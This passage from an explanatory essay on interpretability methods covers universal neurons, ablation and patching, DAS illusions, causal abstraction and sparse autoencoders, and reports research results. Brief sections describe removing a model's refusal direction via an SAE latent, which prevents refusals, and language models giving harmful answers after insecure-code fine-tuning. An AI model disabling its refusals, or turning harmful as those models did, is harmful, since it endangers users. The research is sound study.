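These results are evidence against an accident but not against a shortcut, because every network was trained on the same data. Suppose a real cause would make circles and squares share a neuron in every run, while chance would do so in half of them. Each run in which they share a neuron then doubles the odds in favour of a real cause, and ten such runs multiply the odds by 1,024. But a shared property and a shortcut would both make them share a neuron in every run, as would packing if circles and squares never appear in the same image. More runs therefore don't change the odds between these explanations.

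### How many neurons recur

In a real network, the researcher must first find the corresponding neuron. Neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so neuron 12 in one network has no connection to neuron 12 in another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) matched neurons by their activations across five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random start. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated most strongly with it.

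With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will have some correlation by chance. To correct for this, the researchers randomly mixed the neurons within each layer of the other model, found the best match among the mixtures, and subtracted its correlation. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other four models, exceeded 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed (1.27%). The share was similar in another language model, Pythia-160M (1.26%), and higher in the small GPT-2 (4.16%).

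The neurons that recurred usually had a clear interpretation. Many responded to a particular word or part of a word. Others responded to a letter of the alphabet, to any word that followed a comma, or to medical text. They were inactive most of the time but occasionally had very high activations, as we would expect of neurons that each respond to one feature.

The percentage depends on the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tried several cut-offs at three stages of training the small GPT-2. At the last stage, 11.3% of neurons recurred with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. These shares had grown only slightly since the first stage, when 4.7% passed the 0.5 cut-off, and more than 80% of the neurons that recurred at one stage still did so at the next. Whether a neuron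 will have a counterpart therefore seems to depend mostly on what happens early in training.

The other 90% or more of neurons do not necessarily represent accidental features. Suppose one network has a neuron for circles and squares, and another has a neuron for circles and triangles. If the shapes are independent and equally common, the activations of these two neurons have a correlation of only 0.5, which falls below the cut-off once we subtract anything for chance. Yet the two networks may represent exactly the same shapes and differ only in which ones share a neuron.

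This happened in the toy networks that Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained for *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. The networks in each pair had the same size and training data but started from different random weights. With 64 features and 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly every feature. Yet when the researchers compared how the features were distributed over the neurons, almost no neuron had a match in the other network with a correlation above 0.5.

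Methods that compare whole layers have a similar problem. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated what happens when two networks represent the same n features in m neurons but arrange them at random. On two common measures of similarity, where 1 means a perfect match, the expected score is about

m/(m + n + 1)

With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, the score is 0.09, although the features are identical. Two networks that share only some features can score higher if they have more neurons. Networks trained on the same data probably don't arrange their features quite so independently, so the effect on real scores should be smaller.

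According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), a 2016 study found that groups of neurons in separately trained image classifiers covered the same low-dimensional spaces, but the individual neurons within those spaces differed. So if the circle-and-square neuron doesn't reappear after retraining, this suggests that the pairing is arbitrary, not that the circle or square feature is.

Recurrence is more informative than its absence, and it seems to go with interpretability. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) automatically scored each neuron's interpretability and looked for its best match in another model. Across four image classifiers with different designs, neurons with higher scores tended to have closer matches in all twelve comparisons between models. The tendency was weaker in three language models, and in recordings from the brains of two macaques it was weak enough to be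 due to chance.

This makes interpretable neurons less likely to be products of one random start. But the four classifiers had all learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the GPT-2 models had all learned from the same text. The neurons in Mu and Andreas's language network that responded to single words would presumably recur if someone retrained the network on the same sentence pairs. A neuron can be easy to describe and appear in every network because it has learned a simple shortcut present in all the training data.

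### Changing the training data

Testing for a shortcut by retraining requires changing the data. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) made a change similar to recolouring the circles and squares. They generated images containing several objects with different shapes, colours and textures, and trained networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first, every combination of shape, colour and texture was equally likely. In the second, triangles could be any colour, but only triangles could be red. In the third, every triangle was red and no other shape was.

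The network's vector for each property was the direction of a linear probe trained to separate images with that property from images without it. When colour and shape were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the vectors were slightly similar. When red and triangle always went together, they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same property.

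The change in the data therefore turned two separate directions into nearly one, but it is less certain that the change took place in the network. In the third version, "red" and "triangle" describe exactly the same images if the images used to find the vectors follow the same rule as the training images. Two probes trained on those images would have identical labels, so they would find similar directions whatever the network has learned. Finding out what it has learned would require training the probes on images in which colour and shape vary independently.

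Nicolson and colleagues also showed how overlapping vectors can mislead. TCAV, a common test of whether a network uses a property to recognise a class, measures how many images of the class get a higher score for that class when the activations move slightly along the property's vector. Red should not matter for the class "striped triangles". In the network trained with independent colours, only the vectors for stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores in several layers. In the network trained on images where only triangles could be red, the vector for red also had high scores.

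They regard the high score for red as misleading. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so they think it probably wasn't using colour. Those results show that the network could recognise striped triangles that weren't red. But red might still have made it more likely to classify a shape as a triangle, and if the test images followed the same colour rule, this would never have caused a mistake. Testing the network on a striped red square would settle this, for the same reason that a red triangle is useful in our example. If the network classified the square as a striped triangle, the score for red was not misleading.

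Retraining on new data shows what a network can learn, but it doesn't show what a neuron in the original network responds to. Suppose a network trained on recoloured shapes still has a neuron for circles and squares. Such a neuron can then form without the colour red. The neuron in the original network may still respond to red, because red was available during its training and, as Hermann and Lampinen found, networks tend to favour colour over shape. Checking this requires showing the original network a blue circle and a red triangle.

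Recolouring the data changes the course of training, even from the same starting weights, so a pairing might disappear for reasons unrelated to colour. It is therefore safer to compare ten networks trained on each dataset than just one. If circle and square share a neuron in all ten original networks but in only about half of the recoloured ones, the rate expected by chance in the pentagon, then the colour red probably caused the pairing.

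## Does intervening on the neuron settle the question?

New images and newly trained networks show what correlates with a neuron's activation. Researchers can also change the activation while the network is running and see whether the output changes. If it does, the network uses the neuron. But a network uses its shortcuts too, so this result doesn't show that circles and squares have anything in common.

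Take the robot that must decide which tiles to turn before they fit their slots. Suppose a neuron has activation 1 for circles and squares and 0 for triangles, and the robot leaves a tile alone when the score 2 × activation − 1 is positive. A researcher could intervene in several ways:

- Ablation sets the activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs. At zero, the score for a circle or a square falls from 1 to −1, and the robot turns tiles that already fit.
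- Activation patching copies the activation from one input into the network's run on another. With a circle's activation, a triangle gets a score of 1 and the robot doesn't turn it.
- Steering adds a fixed amount to the activation on every input. Adding 1 makes the robot leave every tile alone.

Intervening on the neuron gives the same results whether it responds to quarter-turn symmetry or to the dark border that only circles and squares had in training. These explanations differ in what activates the neuron, but the interventions only test the effects of its activation.

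A neuron that only packs unrelated shapes together can pass these tests too. The five shapes in the pentagon are unrelated by construction. When only a circle is present, setting neuron 1 to zero lowers the circle reading from 1 to 0.35 and raises the triangle reading to 0.56. The same ablation lowers the reading for a lone square by the same amount. Adding 1 to neuron 1 on an empty image gives readings of 0.81 for both circle and square and negative readings for the other shapes. A researcher could easily mistake these results for proof of a "circle or square" concept.

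Patching between the two shapes is sometimes more informative. For example, a neuron might have activation 1 for circles and −1 for squares. If copying a circle's activation into a run on a square makes the network output "circle", then later layers distinguish the two values. But neuron 1 of the pentagon has activation 0.81 for both shapes, so copying it from one to the other changes nothing, whatever the later layers do.

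An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because other neurons may carry the same information or later layers may compensate. Gandelsman and colleagues found both problems in CLIP. When they replaced every neuron in one layer with its average activation and ran the rest of the network on the result, CLIP still classified 52.3% of photographs correctly. When they removed only those neurons' contribution to the output through later attention layers, accuracy was 29.6%.

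An average effect can also hide opposite effects on different inputs. In one experiment, steering smoothly raised a language model's average support for gun rights, but its answers to a sizeable share of the individual questions moved in the opposite direction. Suppose steering raises the score by 0.5 for 70 circles and lowers it by 0.3 for 30 squares. The average change is +0.26, which suggests one common role, although the neuron has opposite effects on the two shapes. It therefore helps to report the effect for each shape separately. The researcher should choose the groups beforehand, since anyone who tries enough groupings will find some that differ by chance.

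### Ships and cars in CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues also showed that an odd pairing inside CLIP can change its answers. They measured each neuron's effect on the output through later attention layers and found that it was significant for less than 2% of images. This effect pointed roughly in one direction in the space CLIP uses for both images and text, so they could describe it with a short list of words. One neuron's list included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effect showed both boats and cars.

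They used such lists to design misleading images. To make CLIP mistake a cat for a dog, for instance, they looked for words linked to dogs in the relevant neurons, such as "elephant". A language model then wrote descriptions that combined a cat with some of these words but didn't mention dogs, and an image generator drew them. The researchers removed images that lacked a cat or contained a dog.

The table gives the number of images out of 100 that fooled CLIP, averaged over three attempts. For comparison, the researchers also took words from random neurons, and words whose CLIP embeddings best matched the difference between the two classes.

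| Object in the image | CLIP's wrong answer | Relevant neurons | Random neurons | Matching words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship | Automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse | Automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Most of the images failed, but the relevant neurons did better than either comparison in every row. The advantage was clearest for dogs and small for birds, where the results varied a lot between attempts. So an association that looks accidental can affect what a network does.

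The experiment doesn't show that the association is accidental. Yachts, motorhomes and cabriolets are all vehicles used for leisure, which might be what the neuron responds to. The misleading images would work equally well if CLIP used one neuron for both boats and cars to save space, or if boats and cars often appeared in the same training photographs.

### A patch that creates its own effect

Researchers often don't know which neuron or direction represents a feature, so they search for one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as the researcher predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed through a route the network doesn't normally use.

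Their simplest example works with two neurons and a separate route that makes the real decision. Applied to the robot, it looks like this:

- Neuron A is active but ignored. It is 1 for circles and squares and −1 for triangles, but no later layer reads it.
- Neuron B is influential but inactive. It is 0 for every image, but later layers would add twice its value to the score.
- The separate route contributes 1 to the score for circles and squares and −1 for triangles.

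Patching along a direction replaces an input's position along that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Suppose DAS finds the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71), which combines A and B equally, and we patch from a circle into a triangle:

1. The circle's activations are (1, 0), so its position along v is 0.71.
2. The triangle's activations are (−1, 0), so its position is −0.71.
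3. Patching adds the difference, 1.41, times v to the triangle's activations. That is (1, 1), so they become (0, 1).
4. Neuron B is now active and adds 2 to the score, which rises from −1 to 1.

After the diagonal patch, the robot treats the triangle like a circle. Patching A alone does nothing because no later layer reads it, and patching B alone does nothing because it is 0 for both images. Copying both neurons completely has no effect either. The diagonal patch works because it uses the difference in A to switch on B, something no image does.

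Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". They looked for a direction that represents which name came first. One search covered the neurons of a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes little to this task. The other covered the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their outputs.

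The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. For the neurons, the ignored part of a direction is the part that the layer's output weights cancel. For the residual stream, it is the part that the main attention heads for this task do not read.

| Patched part | Layer's neurons | Residual stream |
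|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Without the ignored part, the direction in the layer's neurons lost most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so the effect is weak evidence about what the layer had learned.

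### The reply and the evidence since

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that a feature's direction will usually have some part that later layers don't use, because nothing in training forces activations to avoid such directions. They therefore see dependence on an unused part as an ordinary fact about how networks represent things.

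They also argue that the test can reject a sound direction. In the robot example, we can treat the separate route as a third neuron, which clearly carries the decision. Removing the ignored part of that neuron's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this has only 20% of the original effect.

That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. If we rescale it to length 1, as the definition of patching requires, it regains its full effect. But what remains of the misleading diagonal does too, because the output of a single-output network depends on only one direction. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test separates sound directions from misleading ones.

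The dispute over GPT-2 is partly about how large an effect has to be to count. Patching the direction in the layer's neurons made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several parts of a network usually contribute to one answer, so it matters if patching a single part removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name. They had a similar result for factual recall, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work for any other facts.

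*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares each learned direction with copying the whole state at the same place, a baseline that requires no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the robot example, the diagonal raises the triangle's score by 2, the direction at right angles to it lowers the score by 2, and the whole has no effect.

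Such excesses are common. On a standard collection of language tasks, DAS had a median score two to three times that of copying the whole state. Changing only the training objective, from maximizing the effect to matching the network's own, removed most of the excess. But an excess doesn't make a direction worthless. The direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

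In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often patches work through routes the network doesn't normally use. They added hidden routes to four language models. These routes were inactive on every test sentence, so the models' answers did not change. On a task about "he" and "she", when the hidden routes worked through unusual activity in single neurons, DAS relied mainly on them in 81% to 100% of its successes.

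In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on later neurons being outside their normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement depended on such activity when the researchers barred DAS from the direction it would normally find and from the strongest component of the activations. However, the check caught at most 2.6% of planted hidden routes made of individually normal activations in an unusual combination, so the low rate in unmodified models can't rule out such routes.

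*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) illustrates a related problem with two neurons that vary with the input but always cancel each other's effect on the output. Patching only one of them stops the cancellation and makes that neuron look important. The paper describes such exact cancellation as unlikely in practice.

A patch can also mislead when it combines two directions that the model normally uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) linked the gender of a sentence's subject to the number of its verb in Pythia-1B, a small language model. Under their intervention, the model appeared to use "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman", although it does not do this. One direction distinguished men from women, another changed the verb, and the fitted map connected them.

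They found a more plausible case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Their map seemed to locate a variable for carrying the one. But removing the two dimensions it used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence against the variable, but not proof, because other parts of the model might have compensated.

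### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers often want to test whether a network follows a whole procedure, such as "check for quarter-turn symmetry, then decide whether to turn the tile". In a framework called causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. A map specifies which part corresponds to which variable.

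Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network matches almost any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output is reachable from every layer. The map can then work rather like a lookup table. Each set of activations corresponds to one input, so the map can replace it with new activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm would give.

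Their experiments suggest that training can find such maps. With a flexible map, randomly initialised language models, which had learned nothing, perfectly matched an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task. Two trained models that were too small to solve the task also matched the algorithm well. By the same method, a researcher could find a "quarter-turn symmetry" variable in a robot network that responds only to borders.

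Philosophers have long discussed a similar worry, that under a suitable translation almost any physical system would count as running almost any program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that many had assumed causal requirements would rule this out. The result for neural networks shows that these requirements alone are not enough.

One safeguard is to apply the same method to random networks, which have learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists showed the need for proper statistical corrections by scanning a dead salmon and finding apparent brain activity without them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws the same lesson for neural networks, using random ones for comparison. If a map scores 95% on a trained network and 94% on a random one, most of the score comes from the map. A large gap shows that training made a difference, but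 it doesn't exclude a shortcut, because a random network hasn't learned the shortcut either.

### What makes a causal test informative

The simplest restriction is to intervene on a neuron chosen in advance. This requires no map, although changing one neuron can still produce a combination of activations that no input would. If the feature might be spread over several neurons, a linear map is the next simplest choice. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the fit of linear maps followed the network's performance during training much more closely than the fit of flexible maps did. *Parasite Features* shows that even linear maps can connect unrelated directions, so this restriction has to be combined with others.

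New inputs help most when they differ in details that a map could memorise. A flexible map for the Mary-and-John task worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when all the names were new. For the robot, the equivalent test would use shapes the map had not been fitted to, such as plus signs.

Ablation and patching are also more convincing together. If patching a direction controls the answer but ablating it hardly affects the network's performance, the network may not normally depend on that direction. Copying the whole state then shows whether the effect of patching the direction is larger than any the network itself produces at that point.

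For tests of whole algorithms, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests assigning separate parts of the system to each variable, penalising maps that leave out real influences, and changing several variables at once. The paper says these measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

These tests can't distinguish a shared property from a shortcut, because a neuron that detects a shortcut can legitimately pass all of them. The researcher still needs inputs that have one without the other, such as a triangle with a dark border.

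### Removing what shouldn't matter

Interventions are perhaps most useful when a person can say which features ought not to matter. Suppose the robot network's score is

0.4 × symmetry + 0.6 × border

where each feature is 1 or −1 and a positive score means "leave the tile alone". In training the two features always agree, so the network is always right. On new tiles whose borders have nothing to do with their shapes, the border decides every case, and accuracy falls to 50%. If we remove the border feature, the symmetry feature decides and accuracy rises to 100%. On the training images accuracy is 100% with or without the border, so only the new tiles reveal the benefit.

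A network that had learned only the border would stay at 50% on the new tiles after the removal. The test therefore also shows whether the network had learned anything better than the shortcut.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied this idea to a classifier built on a small language model and trained to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, and on balanced data its accuracy was only 62%. Using a method they called SHIFT, they found the features that affected the classifier's answers and removed the ones they judged by hand to be irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and then to 93% after they retrained the classifier on the original biased data, matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

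Casademunt and colleagues (2025) instead removed unwanted directions during training, a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. They tried it on language models that had started giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after learning to write insecure code. The method made such answers about ten times rarer without changing the training data.

Both methods depend on a person recognising what a feature represents, usually from examples, and examples can mislead in the ways Bolukbasi and colleagues found. They also need directions that represent the unwanted feature and little else. If the robot network used one neuron to represent both dark borders and quarter-turn symmetry, ablating that neuron would remove both the shortcut and the useful feature.

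## Do sparse autoencoders remove the ambiguity?

Researchers most often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate features that share a neuron. They train the SAE on the activations of one layer while the original network stays fixed, and it learns to rewrite those activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They hope that each direction will match one feature of the network. If so, circles and squares would either share a direction or have separate ones.

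### How an SAE works

Each direction belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. We keep the word "feature" for what the original network represents, because a latent may not match any feature. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an encoder calculates the activation of each latent from the layer's activations h:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

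A decoder then adds up the latents' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation:

h′ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts eᵢ, dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c to reduce the average of

|h − h′|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on most inputs. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k most active latents.

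In the pentagon example, suppose the shapes appear one at a time and a TopK SAE with k = 1 has learned the five shapes' directions. A circle then activates the circle latent most strongly, so only that latent stays active, and a square activates only the square latent. Neuron 1's activation alone doesn't distinguish the two shapes, but the encoder also uses neuron 2.

Rotating the pentagon wouldn't affect this separation, because the SAE's directions would rotate with it. An SAE is therefore a better tool than single neurons for the part of CLIP that contains neuron 563, where nothing in particular makes features line up with the neurons.

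An SAE can't recover information that the layer has lost. A triangle and a cross together give the same activations as a star of strength 0.62. An SAE with a sparsity penalty could reconstruct those activations with the triangle and cross latents, at a total activation of 2, or with the star latent alone, at 0.62. The penalty favours the star latent, even though there is no star in the image.

### SAEs in production models

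In 2023, Anthropic researchers used an SAE to find interpretable features in a single-layer language model. It was unclear whether the method would work on much larger models. Templeton and colleagues then applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was in commercial use in 2024. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some latents were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens: about 2% in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

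One latent activated for both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. A coincidence in that text would be unlikely to carry over to pictures, so this is good evidence that the model itself links the two. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that their list of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computations.

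Later SAEs often fix the number of active latents. The SAE for GPT-4o's base model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, had 2.1 million latents, with exactly 64 active on each token. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) treats two other designs as the state of the art. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold.

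By late 2026, researchers also had several related methods, which Barez and colleagues survey. Transcoders reproduce the computation done by part of a network rather than just its activations, and crosscoders are used to look for features that span layers. Some researchers instead train the original network to be sparse from the start.

### When one latent is cheaper than two

Suppose the original network has no ambiguity because each shape has its own neuron. A circle gives activations of (1, 0) and a square gives (0, 1). But in the images used to train the SAE, circles and squares always appear together. The table compares two SAEs on an image with both shapes, using λ = 0.1 and directions of length 1.

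| | Separate latents | One shared latent |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Latent activations | 0.95 and 0.95 | 1.36 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.190 | 0.136 |
| Total | 0.195 | 0.139 |

The shared latent gives a lower training loss than separate latents, even if the SAE has many spare latents. The difference is larger with a TopK SAE and k = 1, because separate latents would leave one of the shapes out of the reconstruction entirely.

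If a square later appears alone, the shared latent responds at about half its usual strength, and the SAE reconstructs both a circle and a square at roughly half strength. The earlier toy network that merged the two shapes gave the same output, but here the network represents them separately and the SAE merges them. A researcher has to consider the network's training set, the SAE's training set and the test images. One warning sign is that the reconstruction error rises from almost nothing to about 0.5 when a shape appears alone.

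Adding images with single shapes doesn't fully solve the problem. The SAE can learn separate latents for circles and squares and still gain from a third one for the pair. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) mentions a similar case from earlier work, in which an SAE may learn a "red triangle" latent in addition to "red" and "triangle".

### Too few latents, or too many

Their own experiments concern SAEs with too few latents. In the simplest one, an SAE with a single latent had to reconstruct two features at right angles. When the features were independent, the latent matched the more common one. When the second feature appeared in a fifth of the cases where the first did, and never without it, the latent's direction also contained the second feature, about a quarter as much as the first. This is close to the direction that minimizes reconstruction error, which, ignoring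 the biases and the sparsity penalty, contains 0.24 times as much of the second feature as of the first.

The researchers call this feature hedging. When the features were negatively correlated, meaning the second was less likely to appear with the first than without it, the latent contained a negative amount of the second. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing when the features were mildly positively correlated, but not when they were negatively correlated or when one always implied the other. An SAE with two latents learned the correlated features correctly. So if circles and squares are correlated and the SAE has no latent for squares, its circle latent will probably respond somewhat to squares.

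Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model, by adding 64 latents to each SAE and training it further. Old latents that had contained parts of the features the new latents represent should then lose those parts. This loss was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was much smaller in wider SAEs but still present with 65,536 latents, the most they tried.

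Adding latents worsens another problem, in which a latent for a general concept stays inactive on some examples of it while a more specific latent activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in the same model that activated for most words starting with S but not for "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead, and its direction contained part of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating this latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but the effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction.

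They call this absorption and found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Since "short" always starts with S, using one latent for both the word and its first letter has a lower sparsity penalty than using two, as in the table.

Absorption could hide a property that circles and squares share. Suppose the network represents quarter-turn symmetry along one direction, roundness along another and four corners along a third, all at right angles and equally strong. A square activates the symmetry and corner directions, and a circle activates the symmetry and roundness directions. An SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by giving each shape a latent along the sum of its two directions, leaving the symmetry latent active only for shapes such as plus signs. A researcher would see a circle latent and a square latent and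 might conclude that the shapes have nothing in common.

The directions of these two latents would have a cosine of 0.5, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. This would be a clue to the shared property but not proof, because unrelated neighbours in the pentagon also have a cosine of 0.31.

### The number of active latents

An SAE can also mix features because too few latents are active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created artificial activations from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with 11 active latents learned all the features correctly. With only 5, every latent mixed several features. Yet this SAE had a much lower reconstruction error than one built from the true features and also limited to 5 active latents (2.73 versus 4.88).

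Choosing the SAE with the better reconstruction would therefore mean rejecting the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit on active latents is too low, training moves an SAE away from the correct solution even if it starts there. Too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct.

Nobody knows the right number of active latents per token for a real language model. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, small groups of latents were best at detecting known properties when about 200 latents were active on each token, while many published SAEs use fewer than 100. The researchers suggest looking for the number at which the latents' directions overlap least. This method found the correct number in the artificial data, but in language models it sometimes gave only a wide range.

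### Different random starts

If an SAE's latents match the network's features, training it again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both learned from the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

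Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with a penalty, trained on GPT-2, had found that more than 90% of latents recurred. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding latents reduced it.

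Latents that recurred were easier to describe on average, but some that didn't recur also had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE was unrelated. So finding no square latent in one SAE doesn't show that the network has no square feature.

Recurrence doesn't show that a latent is correct, either. If circles and squares always appear together in the SAE's training images, the same merged latent can recur in every new SAE. The cut-off of 0.7 is also fairly low. The shared latent in the table has a cosine of 0.71 with the circle direction, so it could count as a match for a latent that represents only circles.

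### Different training data

An SAE's training data can strongly affect its latents. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs with the same settings on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small language model. One learned from web text and the other from chatbot conversations. The researchers then used the SAEs' latents to reconstruct the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations for harmful and harmless instructions.

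It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to do better than a single latent from the conversation SAE. The best single latent in the conversation SAE responded mainly at the end of harmful requests. The best one in the web-text SAE seemed to respond to any reference to harm, including words such as "bomb". Removing the conversation latent's direction from the model also prevented refusals more effectively. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too rare in web text for the SAE to learn a latent for them.

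Only one SAE was trained on each dataset, so some of the difference could come from random initialization. The effect may also be smaller in other models. For Gemma, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that an SAE trained on general text already reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86. Further training on conversations raised the similarity to 0.98.

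### SAEs on random networks

A latent with a clear description may reveal little about what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description from examples, then classified whether the marked words in a text were where the latent was active.

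The descriptions were often about as accurate for random models as for trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. They were close to useless in a control test that gave each word new random starting numbers every time it appeared. A random network normally gives a word the same starting numbers each time, so an SAE can still find latents for particular words.

The latents did differ in the range of words they responded to. In random models, latents in every layer tended to respond to one word or a few. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract features. The accuracy of the descriptions did not reflect this effect of training.

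In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In some versions they fixed the encoder or decoder directions at random values. In another, they let the decoder directions change but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting directions at 0.8 or above. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on how accurately their latents could be described (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted changes to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

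The version with movable directions is not entirely random, however. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, so it could capture part of the feature but couldn't match it.

The same researchers also tested SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the features, while a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43%, and the other three designs found 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. An SAE may therefore miss the feature for an unusual shape. The choice of design also matters a great deal. TopK can recover features well under simple conditions, even though Paulo and Belrose found it less stable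 in language models.

### The case for using SAEs

An SAE can be more useful than single neurons even if it misses some features. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared the two in Gemma-2-2B. For each of four parts of speech, they selected the 80 neurons with the highest average activation. About 38% of these neurons were the same for all four. The overlap was 18% for an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and lower still for a wider SAE.

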